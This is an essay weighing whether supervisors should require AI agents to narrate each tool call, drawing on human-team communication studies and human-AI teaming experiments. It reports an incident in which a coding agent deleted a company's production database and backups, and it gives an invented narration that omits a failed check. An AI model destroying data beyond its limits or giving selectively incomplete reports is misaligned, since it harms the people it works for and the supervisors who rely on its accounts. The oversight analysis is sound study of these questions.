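# Should AI agents have to narrate their work? Communication costs in human teams and the oversight of live tasks

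## The question, and the argument from human teams

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. Each tool call is one action, such as running a command or editing a file. The agent's supervisor is the person who answers for its work and can stop or redirect it. One way to keep supervisors informed is narration, the agent's own running account, written for a reader, of what it is doing or about to do. Research on teams gives a reason to doubt that supervisors should require narration. Talking has drawbacks in human teams, and in one experiment with an AI teammate, *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), scores were lowest when messages went both ways.

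Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server. The agent makes 120 tool calls in an hour, about one every thirty seconds. Nearly all are routine steps, such as listing tables, copying rows and comparing counts, but call 100 permanently deletes the old copy. The migration is a live task, meaning that its actions take effect while the work is under way, so a correction may come too late to help. Should the supervisor require the agent to write a sentence describing each call before making it?

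Something close to call 100 has already happened. According to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, on April 24, 2026, with a single call to the company's cloud provider. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident database, puts the outage that followed at 30 hours. In nine seconds, a person could read a sentence but would hardly have time to doubt it, check it, and stop the agent.

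The demand for a sentence per call is realistic too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, built a benchmark that tests whether personal agents remember how their users like to be helped. Its settings for progress reports include "Silent", "Bookend" and "Full narration", which means one sentence for every call the agent makes. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, treat "process narration" as a separate behavior when they describe how agents carry out everyday tasks. Some developers already require a lighter version. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces a coding agent's standing instructions to give updates "at reasonable intervals" on longer tasks, in plain language and about ten words at most. Other agents give few updates unless asked. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, that model writes fewer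 updates than its predecessor during long stretches of tool use, and users see it go quiet for minutes at a time.

### How an agent works through a turn

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Anthropic's agents run on much the same one. The software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the user's request and everything that has happened so far. The model reads the prompt and writes a response. If the response contains a tool call, such as a command that counts the rows in a table, the software runs it and adds the output to the prompt. The model then reads the longer prompt and writes again.

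The cycle normally ends when the model writes text without a tool call. At that point the software shows the text to the user and waits. Bolin calls everything between the user's message and this final text one turn, and notes that a single turn could contain hundreds of tool calls. The whole migration can therefore be one turn. (Anthropic's documentation uses the same word for a single pass through the cycle. Bolin's wider sense is more useful here, because the end of that stretch is when the user gets control back.)

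The model can put a sentence and a tool call in the same response, and the software then runs the call immediately unless someone has set it to ask for approval. The supervisor sees "I'm removing the old copy" at about the moment the old copy disappears, so a sentence before every call gives the supervisor almost no time to step in. Getting more time requires something besides narration, such as a permission rule that makes the software wait, or what Anthropic calls a hook, which is code that inspects a call and can block it before it runs.

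If the model instead writes the sentence alone, with no call attached, the turn ends. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes this as an occasional fault deep in long sessions, where the model writes "I'll now run X" without making the call, and the work stops until the user types "continue". A halt like that would be welcome at call 100, but at call 37, with the supervisor at lunch, it delays the work by an hour. Anthropic's remedy for messages that the user must see exactly as written is a separate tool that displays text on the user's screen. Sending the message is then a tool call, so the turn continues.

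### Three records of call 100

A supervisor who wants to know what the agent is doing could look at three things, which people easily confuse. Here is what each might contain at call 100 in an invented but ordinary case.

The narration might read, "The new database is running and row counts match on 41 tables, so I'm removing the old copy." The agent writes this for the supervisor and chooses what to include.

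The software around the agent records each tool call and its result in an action log, without the agent's help. The line for this call would be something like `14:50:07 shell dropdb --host=old-db customers exit 0`, with the time, the tool, the exact command and a code for success, but no reason for the call. The log also holds the 99 earlier calls. Two of them were attempts to count the rows in a 42nd table, invoices, and both timed out.

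The reasoning trace is the text the model produces while working out what to do, and the model does not write it as a report. It might read: "41 of 42 match. Invoices timed out twice, probably load. Old server's disk nearly full. Task says remove the old copy after verification. Go ahead."

The narration is entirely true, but it is not a faithful report because it leaves out the invoices. A faithful report matches what the agent did and includes everything the reader needs to judge it.

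In real products the three are harder to separate. The sample records that Bolin prints list the model's reasoning, its tool call and the tool's output as separate items, but the reasoning item consists of a short summary and a block of encrypted text, so the user can read only a summary of the trace. With Claude Fable 5.1, some narration has moved into the trace. The model's short notes between calls, on what it has found and what it will do next, arrive inside the blocks that carry its reasoning. Under Anthropic's default settings those blocks come back empty, so a model can write these notes without its supervisor receiving any of them.

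### Fitting work together and catching faults

The research on human teams is mostly about people who share a job. Two engineers might share the migration, with one copying tables while the other points the company's applications at the new server. The message "Customers is done, you can switch" is useful because the second engineer can now act. But one person has to stop to write it, the other has to stop to read it, and either may get it wrong. Coordination cost is the time, attention and errors that come with fitting partners' work together, including sending and reading messages. Partners can avoid some of it through implicit coordination, in which they watch and anticipate each other's actions and adjust their own without sending messages. If the second engineer can see the tables fill up on the new server, the first doesn't need to report that they have been copied.

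Communication is two-way if both partners can send and receive messages during the task, even when one of them says nothing.

Oversight, by contrast, means watching an agent's work in order to detect and stop errors or misconduct. The supervisor of the migration has no work to coordinate with the agent's, so "Customers is done" changes nothing for this person, while "One table failed its check and the next step is permanent" changes a great deal. A message that helps partners coordinate is useful on an ordinary day because it saves time or prevents collisions. A message that lets someone catch a fault may be useless 119 times and still be worth sending for the one time it matters, provided that the supervisor is paying attention then. That condition matters because, according to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), people can be expected to monitor AI systems poorly, and transparency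 helps only once a person's attention is on the system.

Writing on agent design tends to put both purposes under one heading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five things that the user of a working agent wants to know:

- what it is doing right now
- why it made a decision
- which tools it used, and with what inputs
- where the user should intervene
- whether the user can undo an action

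Reporting what the agent is doing right now mostly shows progress, and the guide's reason for doing so is that "silence breeds distrust". An action log covers the tools and their inputs better than any narration could. Where to intervene and whether an action is reversible are questions of oversight, and at call 100 they are the only two that matter much. A sentence before every call could serve any of the five purposes, depending on what the supervisor asks the agent to include.

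### The argument in four premises

The case against required narration is easiest to examine when each step stands on its own:

1. Two-way communication lowers the performance of human teams by adding coordination cost.
2. Required narration is communication of that kind.
3. It therefore burdens the agent or the supervisor.
4. Supervisors should not require what lowers performance.

These claims would imply that the migration's supervisor should let the agent work in silence. The argument is plausible. It starts from a documented drawback of communication in teams and ends in advice that many busy people would welcome. But each step needs different evidence.

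Establishing the claim about human teams would take a comparison in which similar teams do the same task with more and less communication, and the teams that talk more do worse on balance because talking takes time and attention and causes errors. Showing only that messages have these effects would not be enough. There are signs in both directions. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) cites earlier research in which team communication predicts performance, to a degree that depends on the task and on who is in the team. It also notes that the social processes that make people willing to speak up take time and mental effort that could have gone into the work. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams talked more often and for longer than teams with an AI member, and the researchers suggest that reduced talk may have contributed to the mixed teams'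 lower performance. That is a correlation, and teams may talk more because they already work well together. Still, a defender of the argument probably has to replace "communication lowers performance" with a narrower claim about particular kinds of task and message, and then show that the claim applies to a live task under supervision.

Whether the argument from human teams applies to narration depends on where communication costs come from. Narration alone is one-way. The agent writes, and the supervisor may or may not read it. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) describes two-way communication, in which a go-between called Jarvis answers the user's spoken questions about what a working agent is doing and brings the user's feedback into the agent's work. A supervisor who reads narration and can also interrupt is somewhere between the two. People do interrupt, and Digital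 Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users do so more often than new users, though they also approve actions automatically more often. If the costs in human teams come from waiting for replies and settling misunderstandings, narration that nobody answers should avoid most of them. If they come merely from having to take in messages while doing something else, narration may have all of them.

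The "or" in the third premise joins two very different burdens, at least one of which must be large enough to matter. Narrating makes an agent produce extra text and run for longer, and may distract it, while a supervisor has to spend attention, which is scarcer. Evidence about one of these burdens tells us little about the other. The known drawbacks of other kinds of message don't automatically apply to narration either. *LHAW* (2026), which deals with tasks of dozens to hundreds of actions, lists three drawbacks of an agent's questions to its user: the interruption, the delay while the work waits for an answer, and the loss of confidence when there are too many questions. A narrated sentence interrupts only a person who is reading, and the work doesn't have to wait as long as a tool call comes with it. Narration can still be irritating, though. OpenAI's guide for voice agents recommends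 short spoken updates because they reassure the user, but warns that badly used ones become filler and make the wait feel longer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers that the interface collapses the model's running commentary once the final answer appears, so a supervisor who looks in only at the end may spend no attention on it but also learn nothing from it.

The last premise is a claim about what supervisors ought to do, and it depends on "performance" having the same meaning throughout the argument. In research on teams, performance usually means a score, such as points earned or tasks finished in the time allowed. If it means that here too, the premise implies that a supervisor should never give up speed for anything else, and few organizations run that way. A firm that requires two signatures on large payments, for example, knows that it pays its bills more slowly as a result.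 If performance also covers what the supervisor would be sorry to lose, including the only complete copy of the invoices, the premise is close to a truism. But then a lower score in a team experiment isn't enough to show that narration lowers performance, because someone would also have to count the losses that the reports prevented.

Anthropic and OpenAI both already suggest instructing agents to stop and ask before a destructive or irreversible action. In the migration, the agent would stop at call 100 and wait until the supervisor replied. This advice does not settle whether the agent needs to write a sentence about each of the other 119 calls.

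## What communication costs human teams

The first premise of the argument is that two-way communication lowers the performance of human teams by adding coordination cost. The part of that cost that comes from messages is known as communication overhead. *Are two naïve and distributed heads better than one?* (Blanchard, Kleitman and Aidman, 2023) reports that MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty (2004) observed that this overhead grows with the amount of speech needed to convey a piece of information. Speaking takes time, and the listener needs mental effort to process the words.

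Communication overhead does little harm when a person has attention to spare, but someone who has none must take attention away from the task to listen. Blanchard and colleagues point to research showing that drivers who talk on mobile phones take longer to notice and respond to changes on the road, and tend to compensate by driving more slowly.

### Anticipating what a teammate needs

Teams can reduce communication overhead by anticipating each other's needs. Entin and Serfaty (1999) measured this with an anticipation ratio, the total number of messages in a team divided by the number that request something. A high ratio means people mostly pass on information before anyone asks. Teams that relied more on anticipation as time pressure rose worked faster, and greater anticipation went with fewer errors under a heavy workload. Anticipation seems to depend on knowing each other's jobs. On a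 Mindworks podcast with Serfaty and the teamwork researcher Nancy Cooke, one speaker recalled that good teams knew their roles, spoke only about the important parts of a situation, and so "didn't talk as much as poor teams".

Entin and Serfaty's idea of implicit coordination covers unrequested messages as well as acting without messages, so it includes all narration. An agent that narrated all 120 calls of the database migration, in a session where nobody asked anything, would have the highest possible anticipation ratio even if none of its sentences were useful to the supervisor, because the ratio measures only whether information was offered before it was requested.

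In 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied which unrequested messages were associated with good team performance. Thirteen teams of four steered simulated robots through nine rooms to find colored blocks and deliver them to a drop zone. The hardest task required six blocks in a fixed color order. Players saw only the blocks in the room they were in and could communicate only by picking messages from a menu. The researchers separated messages about the blocks the team needed next, such as "Room A2 contains a yellow block", from other status updates, such as "I am in Room A1", and compared the five fastest teams with the five slowest.

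On the hardest task, the fastest teams sent messages about the next blocks at a higher rate, and on the easiest task, the slowest teams sent status updates at a higher rate. The result about status updates is better supported, because the other has a p-value of 0.039, which misses the 0.017 threshold the researchers adopted to allow for multiple comparisons. The study had few teams and didn't assign any of them a way of talking, so neither result can prove much about cause. Still, a status update like "I am in Room A1" is uncomfortably close to what an agent writes when it has to describe every tool call.

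The fastest teams weren't quieter, though. On the harder tasks, they sent unrequested messages at a higher rate than the slowest teams did. Questions and commands were only about a tenth as common as unrequested messages, too rare to change the total much. This is a difficulty for anyone who cites the research to recommend silence.

Talking at one stage may also reduce the need to talk later. In *Teams in Transition*, Konradt, Schippers and colleagues (2021) followed 175 teams of business students through two months of coursework. Teams that regularly discussed how they were working reported more implicit coordination at the end, and implicit coordination was associated with greater improvement in their grades. Explicit coordination was associated with less improvement, but the questionnaire measured it with items about whether the team had to "backtrack and start over a lot" and whether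 there was confusion about how to do the task. Those problems would hurt any team however many messages it sent, so the result is not evidence against messages.

### A penny per message

The best evidence that extra talk can do harm comes from an economics experiment, *Silence is Golden* (Charness, Cooper and Grossman, 2015). Participants solved nonograms, which are grid puzzles where numbers along the edges show how many cells to fill in each row and column. Everyone first solved small puzzles alone, as a measure of ability. Some then worked alone on larger puzzles, with nine minutes for each, while others worked in teams of four. The team's leader filled in the grid, and the other three watched on their own screens and sent advice by chat. Messages were free for some teams and cost the sender one cent each for others, while each solved puzzle paid every team member $3 or $5.

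Individuals and both kinds of team solved nearly the same share of puzzles within the nine minutes, 61 to 62 percent. But individuals solved 29 percent of the puzzles in less than half that time, compared with 11 percent for teams with free messages. Part of that gap arose because the researchers made the weakest solvers leaders in half of the team sessions, out of concern that strong leaders would ignore their advisers. After adjusting for ability, they estimated that individuals were 12 percentage points more likely than teams with free messages to finish that quickly. The one-cent price raised a team's chances by about the same amount, enough to close the gap.

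The one-cent price had a surprisingly large effect, but it didn't work quite as the researchers had expected. People sent far fewer messages but put more suggestions into each one, and each additional message then did more harm than before. The researchers' revised version, published in 2020, left out the sessions with deliberately weak leaders and added a second task, made up of questions that depend on a single insight. On that task, teams with free messages did about as well as individuals, and teams that paid did better than individuals. The price had improved the mix of good and bad suggestions. Teams that sent more messages did somewhat better on the insight questions, if anything, so the number of messages can't be the whole problem.

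The design also favors silence because the advisers saw the same grid as the leader, so they could offer only opinions about the next step, not new facts. By contrast, a message that the invoices table has failed its check twice gives new information to a supervisor who hasn't opened the log. Even in the puzzle experiment, weaker solvers benefited from a team. Among people who had solved at most one of the five practice puzzles, those working alone solved 30 percent of the large puzzles, while teams with such a leader and free messages solved 58 percent.

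Besides distracting people, communication may hurt their performance by making them put their ideas into words. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2018) note in *Silence Is Golden* that interacting groups often do worse than the same number of people working separately. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed this on hearing other people's ideas, but Sio and her co-authors asked whether having to express one's own ideas could also be to blame. The same question applies to agents that narrate their work.

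### Two people on one photograph

Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2020), in *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*, used a task closer to ordinary work. They had 195 people classify photographs from motion-triggered cameras in Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. For each photograph, people had to decide whether it showed any animals and, if so, what species they were, how many there were, what they were doing and whether any were young. Everyone trained alone, some on a broad mix of animals and others on antelopes, which are hard to tell apart. They then classified antelope photographs, either alone or in pairs that had to agree on an answer.

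Pairs were slower than individuals, even in the last third of the session, and on most questions they were no more accurate. The exception was naming the species, the hardest question, where people with general training did better with an antelope-trained partner than alone. When two antelope-trained people worked together, their accuracy on species rose by 24 percent from its starting level, compared with 40 percent for those working alone. The researchers advise letting trained people work alone if speed matters, and pairing an expert with a novice if accuracy on a hard task matters more and not everyone can be trained.

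Talking probably accounts for less of this loss than the title suggests. The researchers compared each pair's output with the combined earlier output of its two members. That's reasonable for a manager who pays two salaries, but a pair looking at every photograph together has to work twice as fast as one person to match that total. Much of the loss comes from two people doing one job, and would remain if they understood each other perfectly. The experiment also had no condition in which pairs talked less. In the abstract of the version published in 2023, Straub and colleagues connect the loss to switching into a pair after training alone, and they report that pairs gradually improved, so some of it may come from the unfamiliar arrangement.

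### When the message arrives

Blanchard and colleagues ran the most relevant of these experiments for live tasks, using a driving simulator. They compared 134 people who drove alone with 80 pairs, each with a driver and a navigator who had never worked together. The driver had to reach a destination quickly and safely, and the navigator watched the road and gave advice. Partway through, fog obscured the driver's view but not the navigator's.

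Drivers with navigators had fewer collisions than lone drivers in clear conditions. In fog, they had no such advantage and drove more slowly, even though the navigators could see what the drivers couldn't. The researchers had suspected this might happen, because driving in fog takes so much attention that a driver can listen only by giving the road less attention.

They also judged whether the partners' comments to each other were accurate and came early enough to act on. In clear conditions, pairs with more inaccurate or badly timed talk had more collisions. The quality of the talk predicted collisions better than its volume did, while volume better predicted speed. In fog, even accurate and timely talk went with slower driving, which might be a loss or sensible caution. These findings don't establish causation, since a driver who is about to hit something probably provokes a lot of late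 instructions. But they fit the idea of overhead well, because the same sentence can be harmless on a clear road and a burden in fog, when the driver most needs to hear it.

The 2018 meta-analysis *Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?*, by Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues, also found that the quality of team communication had a significantly stronger relationship with performance than its frequency. Of the eight kinds of measure compared, information elaboration, or how much information members contribute to the task, had the strongest relationship with performance, and communication frequency had the weakest. Marlow and colleagues also describe two earlier meta-analyses in which teams that shared more information performed better, and they note that sharing information only some members know predicts performance better than general openness does.

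A weak relationship with frequency weakens the case that more messages help, but it doesn't support the premise either, which needs a negative relationship. A weak average could also hide teams that talked too much and teams that talked too little. Blanchard and colleagues point out a flaw in the finding about quality. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire after the task, and people's recollections aren't very reliable. Members of a team that has just done well may remember its conversations as clearer than they were.

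The Association for Psychological Science's *Quality Beats Quantity in Team Communications* reports that the effect of communication quality held for teams that met face to face and for teams whose members already knew each other, but not for virtual or unfamiliar teams. A supervisor who reads an agent's text on a screen is more like a member of a virtual team, which is another reason for caution in applying the finding to agents.

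### Engineers in an outage

Software engineers face a version of this problem whenever an online service fails. Laura Maguire, who wrote her doctoral dissertation on the costs of coordination in such work, describes an outage that began at 9:22 a.m., when a user asked in a chat channel whether anyone else was getting 502 errors. These errors mean that one server can't get a valid response from another. By 9:23 five engineers were checking logs and dashboards. By 9:25 they had sent the first notice to a community of more than 77,000 users to slow the flood of reports. Writing the notice took someone's attention at a bad moment, but it saved the engineers from reading many messages.

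In a conference talk, Maguire describes a coordination paradox. Nobody understands the whole of a complex system, so an unusual failure requires several people with different knowledge, but each additional person makes more mental work for the others. Tools meant to help can add to that work. Allspaw (2021), an engineer who has worked on the same problem, notes in his slides that each specialist who joins an outage late needs someone to bring them up to speed, which takes attention away from the repair. He also lists questions for anyone who has to send updates, including who needs to know, how often, in what detail, and who will write them. A supervisor could ask the same questions about a rule that requires one sentence per call.

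Engineers sometimes avoid the burden of communicating with a whole group by leaving the main discussion and opening a side channel where a few of them can think. *The Allspaw-Collins effect* (2023), a Surfing Complexity blog post, quotes Maguire's dissertation on this habit, which she named after the two engineers who first noticed it. She considers it necessary for demanding work but adds that it leaves everyone else "disconnected from the progress" in the side channel.

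This is a real burden of communication, since busy people make an effort to avoid it. The engineers in the side channel can concentrate, but the people outside it lose track of the repair. In the database migration, the supervisor is one of the people outside.

### Teams that do better when they talk

Bourbousson, Feigean and Seiler (2019), in *Team Cognition in Sport*, describe a study that contradicts the theory that expert teams coordinate without speaking. Lausic and colleagues recorded doubles tennis matches in 2009 and found that winning pairs talked about twice as much as losing pairs. Pairs also talked more around the points they won than around those they lost. Effective play often went with one partner asking what the other would do and getting an answer, though a high anticipation ratio is supposed to make such requests unnecessary.

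The tennis study doesn't prove that talking helps teams win, because winning may make people talk more. Tennis also has a pause after every point, when partners can talk without being distracted from play, and few live tasks have such pauses. But Bourbousson and colleagues conclude that even experts need to talk because their shared understanding goes out of date as the game changes, and this applies beyond sport.

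Overload may also do less damage than one would think. In *Coordination, Overload and Team Performance*, Lerch, Cadiz and colleagues (1998) found that the amount and content of communication in management teams predicted both how well the teams coordinated and how overloaded they were. Good coordination predicted success, but overload had no predictive value.

Charness and his co-authors acknowledge that their result is unusual. In the economics experiments they review, teams almost always make better decisions than individuals. They also cite a 1932 study by Shaw in which groups were seven times as likely as individuals to solve puzzles correctly. Most of that advantage came from checking for errors and rejecting wrong solutions. This is a problem for the case against narration, because supervisors want reports so that they can catch errors.

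### More messages, two-way messages or bad messages

If the premise is about the number of messages, it is too broad. The experiment with the one-cent price supports it for logic puzzles, where everyone could already see everything. But the tennis pairs and the fastest teams in the block-hunting task talked more than their weaker rivals, and the meta-analysis reports only that frequency is a poor predictor.

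This research has hardly tested the claim for two-way messages in particular. Charness and colleagues varied the price of messages, which changed how many people sent, but every team member could always write to the others. Straub and colleagues varied whether people had a partner at all, as did Blanchard and colleagues, who also measured how much partners talked but did not control it. Direction did vary in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Andersson and Holm, 2013), an experiment in which two players had to coordinate their choices. When messages cost money, players waited for each other to pay, and games with one-way communication or none became much more common. But this change came from the players' own choices, so the result shows how people respond to a price, not whether one-way or two-way communication works better.

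In a classic 1951 experiment, Harold Leavitt and Ronald Mueller varied whether communication ran one way or both ways. An instructor described patterns of rectangles to students, who had to draw them. In some conditions the students couldn't respond at all, and in others they could ask whatever they liked. Free questions took longer and produced more accurate drawings. Whether two-way communication lowered performance therefore depends on whether speed or accuracy matters more, and accuracy should matter more to someone about to delete a database.

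The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a message lowers a team's performance when it takes attention the task needs and gives the receiver little to act on. The driving experiment supports the claim on timing, and the slow block-hunting teams' status updates support it on content, though both results are correlations. Of the three results, only the one with the one-cent price came from a deliberate change, and there the teams did better as the mix of suggestions improved.

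In the migration, this version of the premise is a reason to leave out messages such as "Now copying table 17", but not a warning about the invoices table that comes early enough to act on. Research on human teams gives very little support to an objection to narration based on messages going both ways, so that objection would depend mostly on the experiment with an AI teammate.

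## Two-way communication between a person and an AI teammate

The experiment in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* paired people with an AI agent. It is the most direct evidence for the second premise, that narration is the costly kind of communication, because the researchers decided who could send messages. It can't support the first premise, which is about human teams, because it included no all-human teams.

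Sixty-eight people, not counting those whose data the researchers discarded, played a real-time cooking game with an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Person and agent worked in one kitchen, and both could see all of it. Everyone played with two versions of the agent, one of which had an extra module for inferring what its partner intended. A person's score with each version was the best of three games. The four groups differed in who could send messages, and these were their average scores:

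| Who could send | People | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.75 | 165.00 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 168.53 | 169.71 |
| Only the person | 17 | 175.59 | 168.53 |
| Nobody | 18 | 177.22 | 180.83 |

With either version, the pairs in which both the person and the AI could send messages did worst. They scored 13 to 16 points (8 to 9 percent) lower than the silent pairs and averaged 0.77 more failures than pairs in which only the person could send messages.

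The group where only the agent could send messages most resembles a narrating agent and its supervisor. Averaged over the two versions, it scored about 10 points less than the silent group. The group where only the person could send scored 7 points less, and the two-way group 15 points less. The two one-way losses add up to slightly more than the two-way loss, so there is no sign of an extra penalty for messages going in both directions. The agent-only group had about two-thirds of the two-way group's loss, so if these gaps are real, the fact that narration is one-way is not enough to defend it.

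These differences may be due to chance. The paper's discussion describes the effect of communication as significant but reports no test of it. With 16 people in one group and 18 in the other, a gap of 13 points would be statistically significant by the usual standard only if the standard deviation of scores within each group were below about 19 points. For a gap of 16 points, it would have to be below about 23. Another result in the table suggests how much the averages move by chance. The module made no significant difference to scores overall, yet when only the person could send messages, the same 17 people scored an average of 7 points lower with it than without it, which is about half the gap between two-way communication and no communication.

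### Why the messages got in the way

Most participants thought communicating with the agent added to their burden. They had to use the mouse to send a message, which interrupted their play. Paying attention to the agent's messages was hard while cooking, so people watched what the agent did and adapted to it. The open kitchen made this implicit coordination easy.

Most people sent less than one message per game, so communication in the two-way group was mostly one-way, with the agent writing to a person who could reply but rarely did. This is a lot like a supervisor with a narrating agent. The time spent sending so few messages can hardly explain a loss of 15 points. If messages caused the loss, most of it probably came from reading them, or from trying to read them while cooking.

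Some participants noticed that the agent's words contradicted its actions. Such messages are worse than a distraction, because the reader has to take them in and then work out whether to believe them. Someone who notices a contradiction has good reason to ignore the agent's later messages and watch the kitchen instead.

*Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) describes an older experiment in which people also preferred watching a robot to asking it questions. In the experiment, run by Fong and colleagues in 2003, people guided a robot through a congested area, and each side could question the other. Most people answered the robot's questions, though some finished what they were doing first. Nobody asked the robot anything, apparently because they thought they could tell its state from how it was performing. When the researchers asked about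 this, some people's answers showed that they misunderstood how the robot worked. Watching a partner takes little effort, but it can leave people with mistaken beliefs that they never discover.

### What the cooking game leaves out

Scoring by the best of three games hides how much a player's scores vary. A player who scores 120, 150 and 180 gets the same result as one who scores 180 every time. If messages sometimes prevent or cause a disastrous game, the best score will mostly not show it. That may be fine for measuring how well a pair can play, but the supervisor of a database migration has more reason to care about the worst run, because the deletion at call 100 is permanent.

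The model is also old, and a newer one might write messages that are better timed and match what it does. Some evidence from teams made up entirely of coding agents suggests that model quality matters. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a messaging tool left the scores of the strongest model's teams unchanged but lowered those of teams with weaker workers, which often misaddressed their messages. But a better model can fix only the agent's half of the problem, because the person at the stove has no more attention to spare than in 2024.

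Two other features of the game matter more for narration. Both partners could see the whole kitchen, so most of what the agent could report was already on the screen, as it was for the advisers in the puzzle experiment with the one-cent messages. The person also had cooking to do, and no one was assigned to check the agent's work. No message could have been useful by leading someone to stop the agent before a serious mistake.

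### One more reply from a robot

Wright and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory, ran an experiment that isolated the cost of one extra message. Thirty-two participants each worked with a simulated robot. The robot searched a building while the participant watched the road in front of it and identified passing people and vehicles. Whenever someone entered the area, the robot asked whether it had correctly understood who they were and what they were doing, and the participant confirmed or corrected it. The exchange ended there for 15 participants, while for the other 17 the robot replied once more to say whether it agreed.

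When something new appeared on the road about every ten seconds, the extra reply made no difference to how quickly people identified someone dangerous (4.0 seconds with the reply, 4.2 without). When traffic came twice as fast, they took 6.0 seconds with the reply and 4.0 without it. Both groups had two-way communication, so that alone can't explain the delay. The delay appeared when people had to watch the message window for a final reply while the road was busy.

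I would be wrong to lean on one comparison here, since the researchers made dozens.

 

Most of the others showed little or no difference between the groups, and Wright and colleagues conclude in their abstract that traffic affected performance more than the robot's style of communication did. The reply was also nearly worthless by design, because nothing the person and the robot told each other could change what happened in the simulation. Still, the result fits the driving experiment in fog, where listening did no harm until the driver had to give the road full attention.

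People may not notice the extra mental work. Those who got the extra reply had longer blinks, which the researchers took as a sign of heavier mental work, but they didn't rate their overall workload any higher. The researchers suspect that the robot's reply made people feel more competent. A supervisor who finds narration pleasant could also be working harder without noticing.

### A human expert posing as an AI

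In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, the all-human teams talked more and did better than the mixed teams, but the details of the experiment make this weaker evidence that communication helps. Teams of three steered a spacecraft through a series of rings in virtual reality, and each member controlled one part of its movement and had only a partial view. In ten teams, all three members were ordinary participants. In the other twelve, the third was "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI but who was really an experimenter who knew the task well.

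The teams with Alice steered through fewer rings, even though they included an expert. Every team played with no talking, with a fixed set of command words, and with free speech. Changing the rule had no significant effect on the scores of either kind of team (p = 0.91 and 0.97). The teams with Alice did worse even when nobody could talk, so a shortage of talk can't be the main reason for their lower scores, although the researchers suggest that it contributed.

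A more likely reason is that people steered differently when they thought their partner was an AI. They made more control movements than people in all-human teams, although Alice made about as many as a human third member did. The researchers interpret the extra movements as an attempt to make up for weaknesses people saw in the AI. The two kinds of team also had different members and took part in separate phases, which could explain some of the gap.

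The useful finding for the case against narration is that speaking freely didn't lower scores in a fast, difficult task, though with only 22 teams, a small drop could have gone undetected. These people spoke aloud and could keep both hands on the controls, whereas players in the cooking game had to reach for the mouse to communicate.

### Writing advertisements with an agent

*Collaborating with AI Agents* describes a much larger experiment, in which more messages were associated with more output. The researchers, Ju and Aral, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or with an agent built on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to produce as many good advertisements as possible for a think tank's annual report. The partners shared a chat window and a workspace, where the agent could write text and choose or generate images. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the agent,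 which could then act or do nothing.

People with an agent sent 56 percent more messages than people with a human partner and produced 50 percent more advertisements per person. Human pairs still produced more per team because they had two people. The agents' text was better, but their images were worse. When the researchers ran a sample of the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

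The experiment shows that heavy two-way messaging is compatible with high output when a message can replace work. Someone who asks the agent for a picture of a professional at a desk doesn't have to make the picture, and people with an agent made 73 percent fewer edits to the text themselves. In the cooking game, by contrast, sending a message took time from a job that the person still had to do. The game also kept running while players communicated, whereas an advertisement doesn't change while people read the chat. The experiment doesn't show that the messages raised output, because the researchers assigned partners at random but let everyone send as many messages as they liked, and nobody worked alone or in silence.

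Among people working with an agent, those who devoted a larger share of their messages to the task produced higher-rated advertisements, while those who devoted more to small talk and feelings produced lower-rated ones. According to the paper's abstract, task messages also raised productivity, but the paper's estimates imply that someone who wrote only about the task would produce only about half an advertisement more than someone who never mentioned it. All of these findings are correlations. Ju and Aral also warn that they may not carry over to high-stakes decisions where errors are serious and irreversible, such as call 100.

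The researchers had to make the model answer a list of questions about the state of the collaboration before it acted. Otherwise, it tended to do things like send the same message over and over, which is relevant to any agent that reports on itself.

### Partners who can't see each other's work

*GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) used another cooking game, in which the two partners worked in separate rooms and couldn't see the whole kitchen. Hot food lost value as it cooled, so each partner needed to know how far along the other was. The human partner in this part of the study was a computer simulation.

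The researchers' assistant, also called GOMA, decides whether a fact is worth mentioning by predicting what its partner will do next, first without the fact and then with it. It scores each possible message like this:

value of telling = KL(partner's plan after hearing it ‖ partner's plan before) − C

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and C is a fixed penalty for speaking. Saying nothing has a value of zero. If the partner would carry on exactly as before, the first term is zero, the total is negative, and the assistant keeps quiet. It uses a similar calculation to decide whether to ask a question.

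Ying and colleagues compared this selective assistant with a silent one and with one that sent an update whenever it finished part of the job and regularly asked how the partner was doing. They added up the time taken, the number of messages and a penalty for cold food, so a lower total is better. The selective assistant scored 58, the silent one 65, and the one with routine updates 72. Messages that changed the partner's plan were worth sending. Routine updates scored worse than silence, but every message added a point to the total, which could explain the entire 7-point gap.

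In a second test, people did household chores with an assistant in a simulated apartment. One version of the assistant mentioned random facts about objects that its partner hadn't seen. This worked slightly better than silence with a simulated partner, which took in everything, because some of the facts happened to be useful. The 12 human participants did no better with it than with silence, because they stopped paying attention after too many irrelevant remarks. Twelve people is a very small sample, but their behavior showed a problem that a simulation can't reveal. Irrelevant messages take time to read, and they also make people miss the relevant ones.

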